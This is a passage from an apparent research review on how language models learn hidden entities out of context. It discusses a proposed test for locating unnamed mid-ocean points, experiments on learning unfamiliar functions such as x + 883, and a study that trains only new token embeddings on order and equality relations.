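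Xia and colleagues' Qwen model, described earlier, shows that a pretrained language model can form positions for places it has never encountered. But it learned a whole invented region from a dense set of distances and directions, rather than adding one unknown place to its existing map of the Earth.

### A mid-ocean test for language models

Researchers could run the test on a large model by giving code names to several famous cities, some small towns, and some empty spots on land and at sea, then training the model on distances from each. They would have to change the system prompt from *Connecting the Dots*, which described every code name as standing for a real city, because it would encourage the model to pick the nearest city it knew.

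Researchers could estimate where the model had placed each spot by finding the latitude and longitude that best fit the distances it outputs for cities absent from training. A point near a known island or city would suggest that the model had linked the spot to that place, as in the Azores example.

To test whether the model can use the position to answer questions about more than distance, researchers could ask whether the spot is on land, what season it has in July, what its time zone is, and whether it lies east or west of Dakar. They should also ask for its coordinates, because an empty stretch of ocean, unlike a hidden city such as Paris, may have no better description than its latitude and longitude.

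A fine-tuned model might still fail because the original model's map of the world is poor in mid-ocean. As a control, researchers could put the coordinates in the original model's prompt and ask it the same questions. Only the questions it answers correctly would be a fair test of what fine-tuning had added.

### Learning unfamiliar functions

The Functions task provides indirect evidence on whether a hidden entity must be something the model already knows as a whole. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 19 functions, including x + 14, 3x + 2, the remainder after division by 2, and a test for even numbers. The inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98, and the model saw each input–output pair about 13 times per function in plain questions. Afterwards, it could write definitions for most of the simple functions, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition.

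Pretraining text probably contains many examples of such simple functions, so the researchers trained another set of models on 20 functions that add or subtract a constant, most of them with unusual constants up to about 900. Inputs now ranged from −1,999 to 1,998. With the same amount of data, each function had about 2,400 plain examples for 3,998 possible inputs, and more than half the inputs never appeared in those examples.

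The models could still write the definition of x + 883 and work back from its outputs to its inputs. No training example stated that definition, but the models had some help because this function was one of those that also appeared in training inside sums and compositions, such as `17 + f(x)`.

If the model had only a stored list of functions, x + 883 would need its own entry, and pretraining would rarely have led the model to create one. A composable representation would instead combine "add a constant" with "883". For functions of the form ax + b, where a and b can each be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, a list would need about four million entries, while a composable representation would need only the operations and the numbers. Wang and colleagues found that one added vector was enough for 3x + 2, which fits either possibility.

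The models' mistakes offer some evidence for composition. They never correctly defined x + 5 when asked directly, although they correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time. Their answers for x + 5 often included x + 1, x + 2 and x + 3, which have the right operation but the wrong number. These errors don't rule out a stored list of functions, because a list that kept similar functions close together could also produce them.

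An unnamed point in the Atlantic similarly combines a familiar latitude with a familiar longitude. If the model represents places this way, it could learn a mid-ocean location just as it learned x + 883.

The functions are an easier case, however. Once the model treats a function as addition, one input-output pair, such as 19 and 902, reveals the constant, whereas one distance leaves a circle of possible locations. Language models have also had much more practice writing expressions such as x + 883, which are common in code and homework, than describing unnamed points in the ocean.

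### Learning without a code name

In Treutlein and colleagues' Mixture of Functions task, described earlier, models had to learn an unnamed pair of functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. Each prompt had three inputs. On the first, the models split their answers between the two functions, and after seeing one output they usually continued with the right one. They did poorly when asked which functions could have appeared, a question that required them to list both and no others.

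The test prompts first showed a training-style question with its answers blanked out, because this helped the models. What the models learned may therefore have depended partly on this format, which partly served as a code name. To limit this, the researchers varied the instructions and sometimes removed the "x =" and "y =" labels, so the models couldn't rely on one particular token.

A pair such as {x − 1, 3x} is unlikely to be a familiar concept, even though each function is familiar. Models may have done poorly because they struggle to learn such new combinations, or because the pair was not given a name. Training on a single unnamed function, or on a named pair, would separate the two explanations.

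### Training only the new tokens

A model could also learn a new entity without any change to its existing weights. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the study described above, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues added new tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the new tokens' embeddings. The tokens began as meaningless random vectors, so the models had no existing entity to match them to. The training data were yes-or-no questions about equality, order or inclusion.

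For order, the training data gave only comparisons between neighbours in a sequence of ten tokens (v₁ < v₂, v₂ < v₃ and so on). After training on these true statements alone, Llama accepted about 98% of correct comparisons between tokens further apart, but rejected only 1% of reversed ones. It answered yes to almost every comparison, so testing only the correct ones would have wrongly suggested that it could reason very well about the order.

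Shaki and colleagues then added reversed comparisons to the training data, which asked whether the larger token was less than the smaller and gave the answer "no". Llama's accuracy on new comparisons was 55% to 65% for tokens two to six places apart, and 90% for those eight or nine places apart. If the model had answered by chaining neighbouring comparisons, it should have done worse on tokens further apart, which need longer chains. The result makes more sense if each token had an approximate position on a line, because distant positions are easier to tell apart.

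Some of this improvement has a simpler explanation. Any two tokens eight or nine places apart include the first or last in the sequence. In training, the first token was always the smaller one and the last always the larger, so the model needed to learn only one fact about either token to order these pairs. Leaving out pairs that contain either token would show how much of the effect remained.

The other relations gave mixed results. With additional examples in training, Llama recognised 62% to 72% of the time that equality works in both directions. Its accuracy was close to chance when it had to infer from other equalities that two tokens were equal. It made the corresponding inference for inclusion correctly 63% to 68% of the time.

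Shaki and colleagues also averaged each token's embedding over ten training runs. In the order task, the averages lay along a curve in the right sequence, much as Llama's own embeddings for the numbers 0 to 99 do. No such pattern was visible in a single run. Llama performed about as well with the averaged embeddings as with those from individual runs. Averaging would probably have destroyed unrelated solutions, so the runs seem to have shared a useful part, while their differences largely cancelled out. Steering vectors for hidden functions might also share a useful part, despite their low cosine similarity.

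The published version concludes that the core reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers. Shaki and colleagues found that the models usually beat chance but weren't consistently right on individual questions. This suggests that training can place new entities, though only roughly, on a simple structure that a frozen language model already has. However, the new tokens may simply have become imitations of numbers, which would be another case of linking to existing concepts. Comparing each token's embedding with those of individual numbers would help check this.

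The same method could test a place in mid-ocean. Researchers would add one token, train only its embedding on distances to real cities, and then ask the model about the place's climate or time zone. With all other weights frozen, the model couldn't build a new circuit for that place's distances. But it could still fail these questions if training moved the embedding in directions that only the existing distance circuit uses, as the hidden-space hypothesis would predict. It might also fail because the vector entered the model too early, since Wang and colleagues could train a working vector for Tokyo only around layers 14 to 16. Repeating the test with vectors added at later layers would help distinguish these explanations.
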